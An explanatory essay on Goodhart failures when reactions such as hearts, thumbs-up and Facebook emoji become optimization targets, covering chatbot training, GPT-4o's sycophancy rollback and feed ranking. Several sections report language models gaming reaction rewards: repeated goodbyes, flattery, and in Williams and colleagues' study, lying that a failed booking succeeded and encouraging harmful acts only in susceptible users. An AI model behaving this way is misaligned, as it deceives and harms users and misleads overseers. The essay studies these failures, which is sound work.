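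When an assistant says goodbye to someone who has just arrived, this is a causal failure, because the assistant is copying what went with hearts without producing the pleasant chat that led to them. The pressure comes from the measuring system, Meta's training process, and doesn't require users to change how they use hearts.

Saying goodbye on every turn looks like extremal Goodhart. A single goodbye at the end of a chat was common in the training data, but repeated goodbyes must have been rare, so the heart model had little data for scoring them. Han and colleagues noticed the repetition mostly when prompts were unclear. A helpful reply to gibberish can't contain much, so the candidate replies may have differed mainly in how friendly they sounded.

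Imitation may also have contributed. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on Meta's role-playing chatbots, removed every emoji from replies before their reward model scored them. The chatbot's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps. They attribute this to language models' tendency to copy the style of earlier turns. An assistant that has said "bye" once may say it again for the same reason, regardless of how the reward model scores the repetition.

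Han and colleagues report visible reward hacking only at the higher weight. But at the lower weight, "bye" had already become nearly three times as common, and follow-up questions had roughly halved. Their comparisons of the lower-weight assistant with the original also include the greeting that received a farewell. The lower weight seems to have prevented the repetition, the part that anyone reading the replies would notice at once.

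### Where the extra hearts came from

The goodbyes explain only a small part of the increase. Out of every million replies, about 7,200 contained "bye" with no heart reward, and 28,000 did at the higher weight. If replies with "bye" kept getting hearts at double the average rate, the additional 20,800 would get about 42 hearts, compared with about 21 without the "bye". That accounts for about 21 of the 280 extra hearts, or fewer if the premature goodbyes annoyed people.

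Most of the remaining increase in hearts probably came from tone. Replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. If users enjoy a warmer assistant in these chats, some of the increase was a real improvement, just as Sketch RNN's viewers did prefer its new drawings.

Some or all of the 28% rise may come from shorter chats, because Meta counted hearts per message and a chat that ends sooner has fewer messages to divide by. In the invented example, cutting chats from seven replies to five would raise the heart rate by 20%, from 0.10% to 0.12%, even though hearts per thousand chats would fall from seven to six. An assistant that asks half as many follow-up questions could easily have shorter chats. Han and colleagues report no chat lengths for the three groups, so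 readers can't tell how much of the 28% arose this way. Counting hearts per user instead of per message would have settled the question.

They also don't report whether users in the three groups came back, felt better or got what they came for. The test shows that training on hearts produced more hearts. Retention data would have been useful, since retention was the reason for choosing hearts, but like YouTube's hours of viewing, it measures use rather than happiness.

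Han and colleagues suggest that future work reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. In their experiment, each reward model scored replies to its own set of prompts, so the helpfulness model did not score the assistant's goodbyes in reply to the heart prompts. The proposed rule should prevent rewards for saying farewell to someone who has just said hello, though a farewell to someone who is leaving could still earn one.

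### The same bias in Meta's characters

Nie and colleagues instead wanted to increase engagement with their chatbots, which play characters that users create on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tried predicting hearts, thumbs, written feedback and whether the user would send another message within ten minutes.

They decided that such predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. Users mostly gave a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common. They also tended not to give one when the chatbot asked a clarifying question, but to give one to the full answer that followed, so a model trained on thumbs-ups learned to prefer long answers over clarifying questions. This could also help explain why Meta AI's follow-up questions halved, although Han and colleagues attributed the drop to users' habit of giving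 a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation.

The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and image requests. A reward model could therefore predict reactions fairly well by recognising the kind of conversation, without judging the reply.

The team's twelfth version shows what can happen when a company optimizes too hard for such models' scores. Before releasing a version, the team checked how often reward models scored its replies higher than the previous version's. A reward model based on user traffic scored the twelfth version's replies higher 70.7% of the time, above the usual 50% to 65%, but one based on internal testers' conversations did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, the number of people engaging rose only 0.05%, and the amount of engagement among those who engaged fell by 2.9%. The previous version had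 raised that amount by 18.2%.

This looks like an extremal effect with real users. The chatbot had moved into a range where the reward model was unreliable, and the chatbot's score rose while engagement did not. Emojis also became much more common. Nie and colleagues responded by treating any preference rate above 65% as a warning, and engagement grew again in later versions. They kept thumbs reactions and the chance that a user would send another message only as extra scores for choosing training examples.

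The researchers had live engagement figures to check against, so they could tell if a reward model stopped predicting engagement, but not if engagement stopped being good for users. Training signals can also conflict. Hearts reward a chatbot for ending a conversation, while the ten-minute measure rewards it for prolonging one, and neither might be in the user's interest.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

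On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. By Sunday the 27th, the company knew something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, began restoring the earlier version on Monday, and completed the rollback about a day later.

The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said in a short statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which had made replies "overly supportive but disingenuous". In a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

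In its longer account, OpenAI described a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one likely contributor. It believed that this and other changes in the update, including better use of memory and fresher data, had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

Suppose the main reward scores a candid reply 1 point higher than a flattering one, and three separate changes each shift the balance 0.4 points towards flattery. If a developer tests the changes one at a time, the candid reply still wins by 0.6 points each time, but with all three in place the flattering reply wins by 0.2.

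The two accounts differ slightly on how new the use of thumbs data was. The short statement mentions thumbs as one of the signals OpenAI uses to teach its models, as if this were normal practice, while the longer one describes an additional reward that came with the update. *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, who took this to be the first time the company had added a separate reward based on thumbs and thought that including thumbs-up data at all was risky. The accounts are compatible if OpenAI had previously used thumbs less directly.

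OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem partly because, like the reward, they relied on user approval. In a small live test, the company looked at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and users seemed to like the new model. But if training had taught the model to win thumbs-up by flattery, counting thumbs-up would make the flattery look like an improvement. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy to check that impression, and it chose to rely on the users' reactions.

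Flattery, like the early goodbye, is a causal failure. People give a thumbs-up to replies that help them and to replies that please them, and pleasing them more is often easier for a model than helping them more. However, no published experiment isolates the effect of the thumbs reward on flattery. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for the same update without that reward. Han and colleagues' results at three weights are much better evidence of the effect of using a reaction as a reward.

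Other parts of training can also produce sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites work that found it in models before any feedback training, and a test of OpenAI's models that did not. It also describes a test in which 11 models took the user's side in a moral conflict 48% of the time, whichever side the user was on, and reports that existing preference datasets reward such behaviour. Removing thumbs ratings from training would therefore reduce only one of the pressures towards flattery.

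### Simulated users who could be manipulated

A flattering model treats most people roughly the same way. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) asked whether training on thumbs-up ratings could also teach a model to pick out the users who are easiest to influence. Because testing this on vulnerable people would be unethical, they used language models to play the users and supply the feedback.

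The experiment started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developers had already trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and training then made replies like those that got a thumbs-up more likely and replies like those that got a thumbs-down less likely. There were four kinds of conversation.

- **Therapy.** Users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and liked being encouraged. The model learned to encourage them.
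- **Booking.** The model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed, which the user couldn't see. The model learned to claim success or to talk the user out of the trip.
- **Advice.** Users were unsure whether to try something harmful and gave better feedback later if they had tried it and enjoyed it. The model learned to leave out the risks.
- **Politics.** Users revealed their opinions in their questions. The model learned to agree strongly, even with extreme views.

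These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. Larger models from another family, with up to 27 billion parameters, learned similar ones. But the simulated users were built to reward bad replies, and Williams and colleagues concede that the advice set-up was unrealistic. In therapy conversations like the simulated ones, many real people would prefer an uncomfortable truth.

They therefore ran the therapy conversations again with only 2% of users susceptible. Those users' background notes hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It still did so when the notes did not describe the susceptible users as gullible, provided that something else set them apart.

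A made-up example shows why a small minority is enough. The figures are the chances of a thumbs-up.

| How the model replies | Ordinary users (98%) | Susceptible users (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidly to everyone | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.788 |
| With encouragement to everyone | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.312 |
| With encouragement to susceptible users only | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.802 |

The best policy for earning thumbs-up is to treat susceptible users differently from everyone else. This raises the average thumbs-up rate by less than two percentage points, so a company watching the total would see a slight improvement. If susceptible users also give feedback more often, they will influence training more than their share of users suggests. If 2% of users gave feedback at ten times the usual rate, they would supply about 17% of it.

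A model has less opportunity for this with paid annotators than with a chatbot's users, who tell it about themselves. It usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its reply, so it can learn what persuades annotators in general but not what would work on a particular one.

### Attempts to prevent it

Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into each round. This did little to stop the harmful therapy replies, even when safety examples made up as much as 75% of the data. It did improve the model's results on standard safety tests, which could make matters worse by falsely reassuring a developer who relied on them.

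They also had GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, read the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. This often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the model stopped lying about the ticket and learned to avoid a thumbs-down by discouraging the trip, which was harder to recognise. For example, it asked whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no clear change in the trained models. Where only 2% of users were susceptible, scores were no different from those before training. That makes sense, because the tests contain few of the personal details that brought out the harmful replies.

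Thumbs-up ratings rise here without users being helped, so this is a causal Goodhart failure. Whether it is also adversarial depends on whether the model has goals of its own. When Williams and colleagues let the model write out its reasoning before replying, it often described a willingness to deceive users, nearly always for their supposed benefit. That reasoning may not reflect what produces the reply, and training may only have given the model habits that earned thumbs-up ratings. If the model did acquire a goal, the failure would most closely match a cobra effect.

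### Evidence from real users

The closest evidence from real thumbs ratings comes from Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. They looked for conversations that could distort users' beliefs about reality, or in which users handed over their moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this received a thumbs-up more often than average, and the pattern held across subjects.

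In the most serious cases, Claude had confirmed users' beliefs that they were being persecuted, or had written romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Some users later regretted sending these messages and said the words weren't theirs, but a rating given during the conversation can't capture regret that comes afterward.

Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand of a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations. The ratings are also observational. People who confide in a chatbot may be more likely to give a thumbs-up whatever it replies, and Sharma and colleagues could not see how the same person would have rated a more cautious answer. But they also used invented prompts to test a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, and it sometimes preferred the riskier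 reply.

Williams and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human feedback made models better at convincing people of wrong answers. Neither that study nor those from Meta and Anthropic trained a model on real users' reactions and then checked whether it treated susceptible people differently.

A company could make that check without exposing anyone to a manipulative model. It could give the same question, with different invented user histories, to a version trained on thumbs and a version trained without them. Suppose the question is whether to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and the thumbs-trained version advises caution to a confident user but encourages a lonely, trusting one to stop. If the other version advises caution to both, training on thumbs would be the likely cause.

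## Anger reactions in news-feed ranking

Facebook was using emoji reactions to rank posts in each user's news feed years before its parent company, Meta, trained a chatbot on hearts. It placed posts likely to draw reactions nearer the top. As Facebook adjusted its ranking formula to get more reactions and comments, publishers and political parties changed their posts to rank higher.

Most of the evidence comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to the American authorities in 2021. The documents cover only part of the company's research, and outsiders know them mainly through newspaper reports.

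### What a reaction was worth

In 2016 Facebook added "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry" reactions to its like button. Merrill and Oremus (2021) reported in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, for The Washington Post, that from 2017 Facebook's ranking counted each of these reactions as five likes. The company reasoned that choosing an emoji showed a stronger response because it took an extra step. In public, it said only that reactions counted "a little more than likes".

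Early in 2018 Facebook made these weights part of a new metric, "meaningful social interactions". Metz gives the launch values in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a comment of some length earned 30. The formula then multiplied the total by a figure for how close the people were, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

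To set the values, staff surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also tested how much likes and comments encouraged people to post again. A researcher whom Metz quotes points out that the document doesn't mention asking people about the content of posts.

Facebook had two goals for the change. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, said it would strengthen people's relationships and improve their well-being, and internal memos show that the company was also worried about a fall in comments and posts. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that the new metric slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of daily users. But when data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many thought their feeds had become worse.

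### A dog photo and a political attack

Suppose a photo of a dog would get 60 likes and 4 "love" reactions, and an attack on a politician would get 20 likes and 16 "angry" reactions. Ignoring comments and closeness for now, the reported weights give these scores:

| Period | Weight of "love" | Weight of "angry" | Dog photo | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 5 | 5 | 80 | 100 |
| From 2018 | 4 | 4 | 76 | 84 |
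| 2020, until the autumn | 1.5 | 1.5 | 66 | 44 |
| From autumn 2020 | 2 | 0 | 68 | 20 |

Under the original weights, the attack ranks higher even though little more than half as many people responded to it. Cutting the weight of a reaction from five to four does not change the order, because the attack stays ahead until that weight falls below about 3.3.

Comments can reverse the order again. If the attack also drew three long comments from people arguing about it, and each still counted for 30 points, its score in the last row would rise from 20 to 110. Anger can therefore raise a post's score even when the anger reaction has no weight, because angry people also write comments.

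The actual ranking used more than 10,000 signals to estimate how likely each user was to respond to each post, and it could lower the scores of posts that Facebook considered harmful. In 2019 a data scientist found that the scores had no upper limit. An average post scored a few hundred, but a few scored as much as a billion. Halving a score of a billion still left it far above average, so a penalty that worked on ordinary posts did not demote the highest-scoring ones.

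### What Facebook found about angry posts

Before the 2018 launch, one employee wrote that a post about buying a coffee might get a few likes, but "Steve Bannon Punches Hillary" would probably get angry emojis and so reach more people. Colleagues agreed this was possible, according to a news report on the documents in Canal Meio.

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that "angry" reactions were much more common on posts with misinformation, toxic political content or low-quality news. In a July 2020 report, researchers wrote that the more "haha" reactions a political or social post received, the less likely its viewers were to find it trustworthy, important or good for their community.

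The angry face was ambiguous. When a user asked for a dislike button, Zuckerberg replied that people could use the angry face. In December 2019, a researcher noted that Facebook was treating an angry face as a request for similar posts, with four times the weight of a like.

Proposals to lower only the anger reaction's weight failed in 2019, partly because staff were reluctant to judge one emotion worth less than another. Facebook cut the weight to zero in autumn 2020. By then staff were choosing between 0 and 0.5, and they asked the communications department which would be easier to defend in public.

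Merrill and Oremus report that after the change, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, and were as active as before. This is better evidence than the 2019 correlations, since true reports of corruption can also make people angry. But Facebook changed the weights of other reactions and stopped counting single-character comments in the same overhaul, so the improvement may not be due to the anger weight alone. Merrill and Oremus do not say how large the improvement was.

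Facebook was less willing to change other parts of the formula. In spring 2020 it stopped boosting political and health posts that seemed likely to spread through long chains of reshares. Staff proposed extending this to other subjects, but Zuckerberg was reluctant. After briefing him, an employee wrote, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," meaning that Facebook would not adopt a fix for the side effects of its new metric, meaningful social interactions (MSI), if the fix significantly lowered that metric.

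### Publishers and parties write for the ranking

In autumn 2018 Jonah Peretti, chief executive of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. He cited a BuzzFeed list of things that almost all white people are "guilty of saying", which drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had been long enough to earn 30 points, the comments would have counted as much as 480,000 likes, or 144,000 with the multiplier for strangers. Peretti said his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". He also had a business reason to complain, because BuzzFeed had lost traffic after the change.

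In an April 2019 report, Facebook's researchers wrote that one Polish party's social media team estimated its posts had gone from 50% to 80% negative because of the new ranking. Spanish parties told the researchers they had learned that harsh attacks got the most engagement. They said they tried not to use them, but "you use what works".

Outside data only partly support the Polish account. Dominik Batorski, whose firm analyses social media, found that negative posts became more likely to be widely shared after 2018. But Stars and Stripes (2021), carrying another Washington Post report, reports his figures as showing that the opposition party Civic Platform turned more negative in 2015, when it lost elections. The governing party, Law and Justice, became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere.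 Parties also had an interest in blaming Facebook for their own attacks.

Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, conceded that with any optimization "there's going to be some ways that it gets exploited", and said a team was working to limit this. Zuckerberg argued that the company had no reason to promote anger because advertisers don't want their adverts next to it.

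The parties wanted votes before Facebook had a ranking formula, so tailoring their posts to it is what Manheim and Garrabrant call adversarial misalignment, much like companies rewording their reports for investors' software. Facebook kept the formula's weights secret partly for fear of helping people exploit them, but this did little to stop the parties, because a party can post 20 messages and see which ones spread.

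The table shows how the two sides' efforts combine by giving the negative share of the Polish party's posts that users would see. The calculation uses the party's estimate and assumes that ranking makes a negative post twice as likely as a positive one to appear in someone's feed.

| | Party writes 50% negative posts | Party writes 80% negative posts |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking ignores tone | 50% | 80% |
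| Ranking favours negative posts two to one | 67% | 89% |

If the party changed its posts because of the ranking, Facebook's formula caused the whole rise from 50% to 89%. But a researcher who compared ranked and unranked feeds after the party had adapted would find a difference of only 9 points, because both feeds would contain posts written for the ranking.

### Twitter's feed and a chronological one

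Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) made that kind of comparison on Twitter, now X, in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets in random order, judging the author's emotions, reporting their own and saying whether they wanted to see such tweets.

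| Participants' ratings | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Reader's anger, political tweets | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

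If the ratings followed bell curves of equal spread, a random political tweet from the ranked feed would look angrier than one from the chronological feed about 70% of the time. Users would want it more than the chronological tweet only about 45% of the time. The ranking therefore lowers value to users much less than it raises anger, but it should raise that value if it is meant to find what people like.

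Milli and colleagues had expected Twitter's ranked feed to make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test whether their rankings keep users coming back. Readers did report more happiness, but also more anger, sadness and anxiety. The ranking apparently favoured emotional tweets in general, and anger stood out among the political ones.

The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole, and the study captured their feeds at a single moment. It also could not measure how ranking had changed what people wrote. As in the Polish example, such changes could make the ranking's full effect larger than the table shows.

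The researchers then ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by how much that person wanted to see them. The resulting feed contained less anger and hostility than Twitter's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Ranking tweets by what people say they want can therefore make a feed more pleasant without making it fairer to their opponents. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without the feed favouring the reader's own side in this way.

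### Experiments that re-rank feeds

Researchers have since changed people's feeds and measured how they felt. Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an experiment led by William Brady with 2,000 American users of Bluesky, a network that lets outsiders rank users' feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election, each participant had a feed ranked for engagement, a chronological feed, or one designed to limit the influence of extreme and very frequent posters.

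Compared with the chronological feed, ranking for engagement increased moral outrage and political content by about 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It also led users to see their network as more hostile to the other party. After the election, people with the feed that limited extreme posters enjoyed Bluesky more than those with the engagement feed. The engagement feed did not significantly change how much people posted, liked or shared, which was the behaviour it was meant to encourage.

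Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, ran a larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X. For up to six months, a browser extension gave 9,386 people either their usual feeds or one of five alternatives, such as feeds that promoted constructive posts or added reliable news. People with the alternative feeds rated the two American parties about 1.5 degrees closer together on a 100-degree scale of warmth. Their well-being did not detectably change, and they reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. Their active use fell by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, but rose by 19 on X.

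The change in warmth is small and is one of ten planned outcomes, so a p-value just under .05 is modest evidence. An earlier result makes the finding more credible. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes a similar extension for X, and Stray and colleagues report that moving polarising posts down the feed for ten days had an effect of 2.1 degrees. But they also cite an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in which a chronological feed left feelings towards the parties unchanged. Removing engagement ranking may improve those feelings less than demoting hostile posts does.

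None of these experiments gave people much reason to change what they posted, because the participants were a tiny part of anyone's audience. Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed everyone's feed, partly because people would then adapt what they post. That is plausible, but people might also learn to imitate whatever the new ranking scored as constructive.

### Noise, provocation and writing for the score

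An angry reaction is a noisy sign of what a reader values. One person clicks it on a report about a hospital closure because she wants others to know, and another clicks it because he thinks the report is false. If angry reactions are a weak sign of value on average, ranking by them produces a regressional effect, but the top-ranked posts will still be better than average.

The ratings for all tweets in Milli and colleagues' audit fit this pattern, because readers wanted the selected tweets slightly more than the chronological ones. But they wanted the selected political tweets less, which noise alone would not explain. For political tweets, engagement seems to have been a misleading sign of value, just as friendly clerks were a misleading sign of high sales in the convenience stores. The chronological feed also had newer tweets from accounts that readers had chosen to follow, which may explain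 part of the gap.

The causal failure occurs when the ranking provokes the emotion it counts. Facebook shows a calm reader a post attacking someone because it predicts an angry reaction. The post makes him angry, and his click helps it reach someone else. The score rises, but nobody is better off. The audit supports the link from ranking to anger, because readers felt angrier after reading the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected. However, that ranking predicted actions such as replies and retweets, not anger itself. Merrill and Oremus do not report how angry Facebook's users felt before and after the company removed the weight.

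Both of these failures could occur even if no author changed how they write. The adversarial failure begins when a party writes a harsher post because it expects the post to spread. To detect it, researchers need to compare how the same authors' posts change after the formula changes with how posts change among authors it does not affect. Batorski's figures cover the period before and after 2018 but lack such a comparison group, and elections and changes of government could also have affected the parties' tone.

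### What engagement does reveal

Defenders of Facebook's formula point out that it gave "love" the same weight as "angry". Reason (2021) notes that users clicked "love" 11 billion times a week and "angry" 429 million times, so love had about 26 times the total influence. The Cato Institute adds that a rarely used emoji should count for more than a like because it shows stronger interest. These are fair objections to the idea that the formula mainly rewarded anger. But ranking compares individual posts, and "angry" clicks were concentrated on the kinds of posts Facebook was trying to limit. In the earlier example, the attack ranked above the dog photo even though the formula valued love and anger equally.

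Anger can also be a good reason to show someone a post. A Facebook employee argued that posts causing anger might be essential to protests against corrupt governments. Someone who reacts angrily to news of a bribe may want to read more about it, and a feed that avoided all such news would serve her badly.

Platforms also need some way to choose which posts to show. Users of X write around 400 million posts a day, and each reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Clicks provide far more data than surveys could, and economists have often trusted what people do over what they say they want. The slightly worse experiences reported in Stray and colleagues' experiment are some evidence that the usual rankings give people things they like. Facebook's 2018 change also had benefits, since users found posts from close connections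 more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) call engagement at best an indirect proxy for the values people say they hold. Platforms can combine engagement with other signals. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts on seven major platforms agreed that many platforms already predict how users would answer survey questions about a post and include those predictions in their rankings. The experts also agreed that this can make users more likely to come back.

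## Which failure dominates under each optimizer

An attention score can fail because pupils pretend to listen, and a heart count can fail because a company trains its chatbot to collect hearts. These failures need different remedies, so it helps to know which one to expect. The table compares the eight cases, and its last column shows how strong the evidence is for the failure named beside it.

| Case | Metric | Goal | Who optimizes | How | Main failure | Evidence |
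|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convenience stores | Friendly displays | Sales | Nobody | Neither | None, but friendlier stores sold less from the start | Good for the correlation, weaker for its explanation |
| Shop and restaurant staff | Smile and courtesy scores | Satisfied customers | Staff | Intervention | Adversarial, by a causal route | Weak, inferred from how the systems work |
| Company reports | Share of negative words | Knowing the company's prospects | Managers | Intervention | Adversarial, by a causal route | Good that wording changed, weak that the score got worse |
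| Classrooms | Attention scores | Attention and learning | Pupils | Intervention | Adversarial, by a causal route | Weak, a few pupils' accounts |
| Smiles and simulated moods as rewards | Predicted smiles or mood | Happier people | Developers | Intervention | Extremal and causal in theory | A thought experiment; small experiments mostly brought real gains |
| Positive text | Sentiment reward | Happy text that fits the story | Developers | Both | Extremal | Second-hand for the weddings, good for the general curve |
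| Hearts and thumbs-up | Users' reactions | Helped and satisfied users | Developers | Intervention | Causal | Good for the early goodbyes, weaker for flattery |
| News feeds | Weighted reactions and comments | Posts that users value | Platforms, publishers and parties | Both | Causal and adversarial | Moderate for ranking, weak for authors |

Training counts as intervention here because it changes the model that writes the scored text. Ranking a feed is selection among posts, but it also changes what readers feel.

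In these cases, people who raise their own scores mostly change the display without changing what it is meant to reflect. Measuring systems fail in more varied ways, depending on how strongly they optimize the score and whether they act on people or only select among them. Part of this is true by Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial failure, but how people raise their scores is an empirical question.

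### When people fake by different amounts

A simple model shows how faking affects a metric. Suppose a hotel uses applicants' smile scores, M, to predict how much they will enjoy the work, G. Let M = G + E, where G has a variance of 1 and the error E is independent of G and has a variance of 3. The score then has a variance of 4, and its correlation with enjoyment is 1/√4, or 0.5. If everything is normally distributed and the hotel hires the 10% of applicants with the highest scores, the enjoyment of those hired averages 0.88 standard deviations above the mean for all applicants.

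Now suppose every applicant learns to smile more for the camera, and each adds 2 points. The ranking stays the same, so a hotel that hires the top 10% hires the same people as before. But if a hotel uses a fixed cut-off of 2.56, which 10% of applicants used to pass, 39% now pass, and the average enjoyment of those hired falls from 0.88 to 0.49. Raising the cut-off by 2 points would fix this completely.

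The hotel can't fix the problem so easily if some people fake more than others. Suppose the amount each person adds, F, has a variance of 5 and is unrelated to the goal. The metric's variance rises to 9, and its correlation with the goal falls to 1/3. The top 10% average only 0.59 on the goal. Changing the cut-off won't help, because the hotel can't tell whether a high score came from enjoyment or from practice.

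The damage also depends on who fakes. The correlation drops to zero if applicants who would dislike the work fake more (a covariance of −1 between faking and the goal). It rises to 0.60, higher than before anyone faked, if those who would enjoy the work fake more (a covariance of +1).

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, give this idea an economic form. Each person has a natural action, meaning what she would do if nothing depended on it, and a gaming ability. What the decision-maker sees is

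x = η + mβγ

where η is the natural action, γ is gaming ability, β is the weight that the decision-maker gives to the data, and m is how easy the data are to manipulate. If everyone has the same gaming ability, the decision-maker can subtract the gaming and recover the natural action exactly. Information disappears only when abilities differ. Frankel and Kartik expect gaming and quality to go together in some settings and to conflict in others. Well-prepared students may also get more coaching for a test, while sellers who buy fake reviews may also cut corners on their products.

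People game a score more when its weight β is larger, because more depends on it. Doubling the weight doubles everyone's gaming and quadruples its variance. In the hotel model, halving the weight would reduce the variance of faking from 5 to 1.25 and raise the correlation from 0.33 to 0.44. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) finds that higher stakes make actions reveal more about gaming ability and less about natural actions, and that showing people's actions to additional observers can worsen the information that existing observers get. A supermarket that uses its smile scores for training could therefore make them less useful for training by also showing them to the managers who decide promotions.

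### What faking costs

People stop faking when it loses them more than it gains them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and can change his data before Jury applies it, but each change has a cost. Acceptance counts as 1 and rejection as −1, so he changes his data only if that gets him accepted for a cost below 2. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original data. In the paper's example, a school admits pupils by the number of books at home, which correlates with success at school. Parents who know the rule can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

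Jury can allow for this if it knows how much effort faking takes. Suppose a hotel wants applicants whose natural smile score is above 10, and each faked point takes an applicant 0.5 units of effort. Nobody will spend the 2 units needed to fake 4 points, so a published cut-off of 10 admits everyone with a natural score above 6. A cut-off of 14 admits exactly the people the hotel wants, but an honest applicant with a natural score of 12 now has to fake 2 points to get in.

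The higher cut-off works only because faking a point takes every applicant the same effort. If gaming ability is unequal, an applicant with a natural score of 7 who needs 0.25 units of effort per faked point can find it worthwhile to reach 14, while one with a natural score of 11 who needs 1 unit per point does not.

Hardt and colleagues show that Jury can come close to the best possible result when costs have a fairly simple structure, as they do with books. For costs in general, finding even a nearly best rule is computationally intractable unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. They tested their method on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming and their estimates of the spammers' costs contained errors.

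Emotion metrics are often very easy to fake. A manager can replace "declined" with "lower" in seconds, and a pupil can face the front while thinking about something else. Changing the company's results or becoming interested in the lesson takes much more effort, so there is good reason to expect people to manipulate the display directly before they try anything more elaborate.

### When the measuring system pushes harder

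If the hotel only selects among applicants and none of them has started faking, the expected goal for an applicant with score m is m/4. The factor of 1/4 is the goal's share of the metric's total variance, as in the formula Gao and colleagues give for the regressional effect. An applicant with a score of 4 has an expected goal of 1, and a higher score always means a higher expected goal.

This rule may hold only for common scores. Suppose that among positive scores, the relation bends, and the expected goal is

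m/4 − m²/32

The hotel has fitted the straight line because nearly all of its data come from low scores, where the two rules give similar answers.

| Score, m | Share of ordinary scores above m | Goal predicted by the straight line | Expected goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16% | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 4 | 2.3% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.13% | 1.50 | 0.38 |
| 8 | 0.003% | 2.00 | 0 |

The main failure changes from regressional to extremal as selection gets heavier. The expected goal peaks at m = 4 and returns to zero at m = 8. A hotel that picks the highest-scoring of about 28 applicants will typically get a score near 4, where the expected goal is highest. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 chatbot replies will get about 6.5, where the expected goal has fallen to 0.3. Only about one ordinary score in 32,000 exceeds 8, so a sample of a few thousand would probably not show that such scores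 are worthless.

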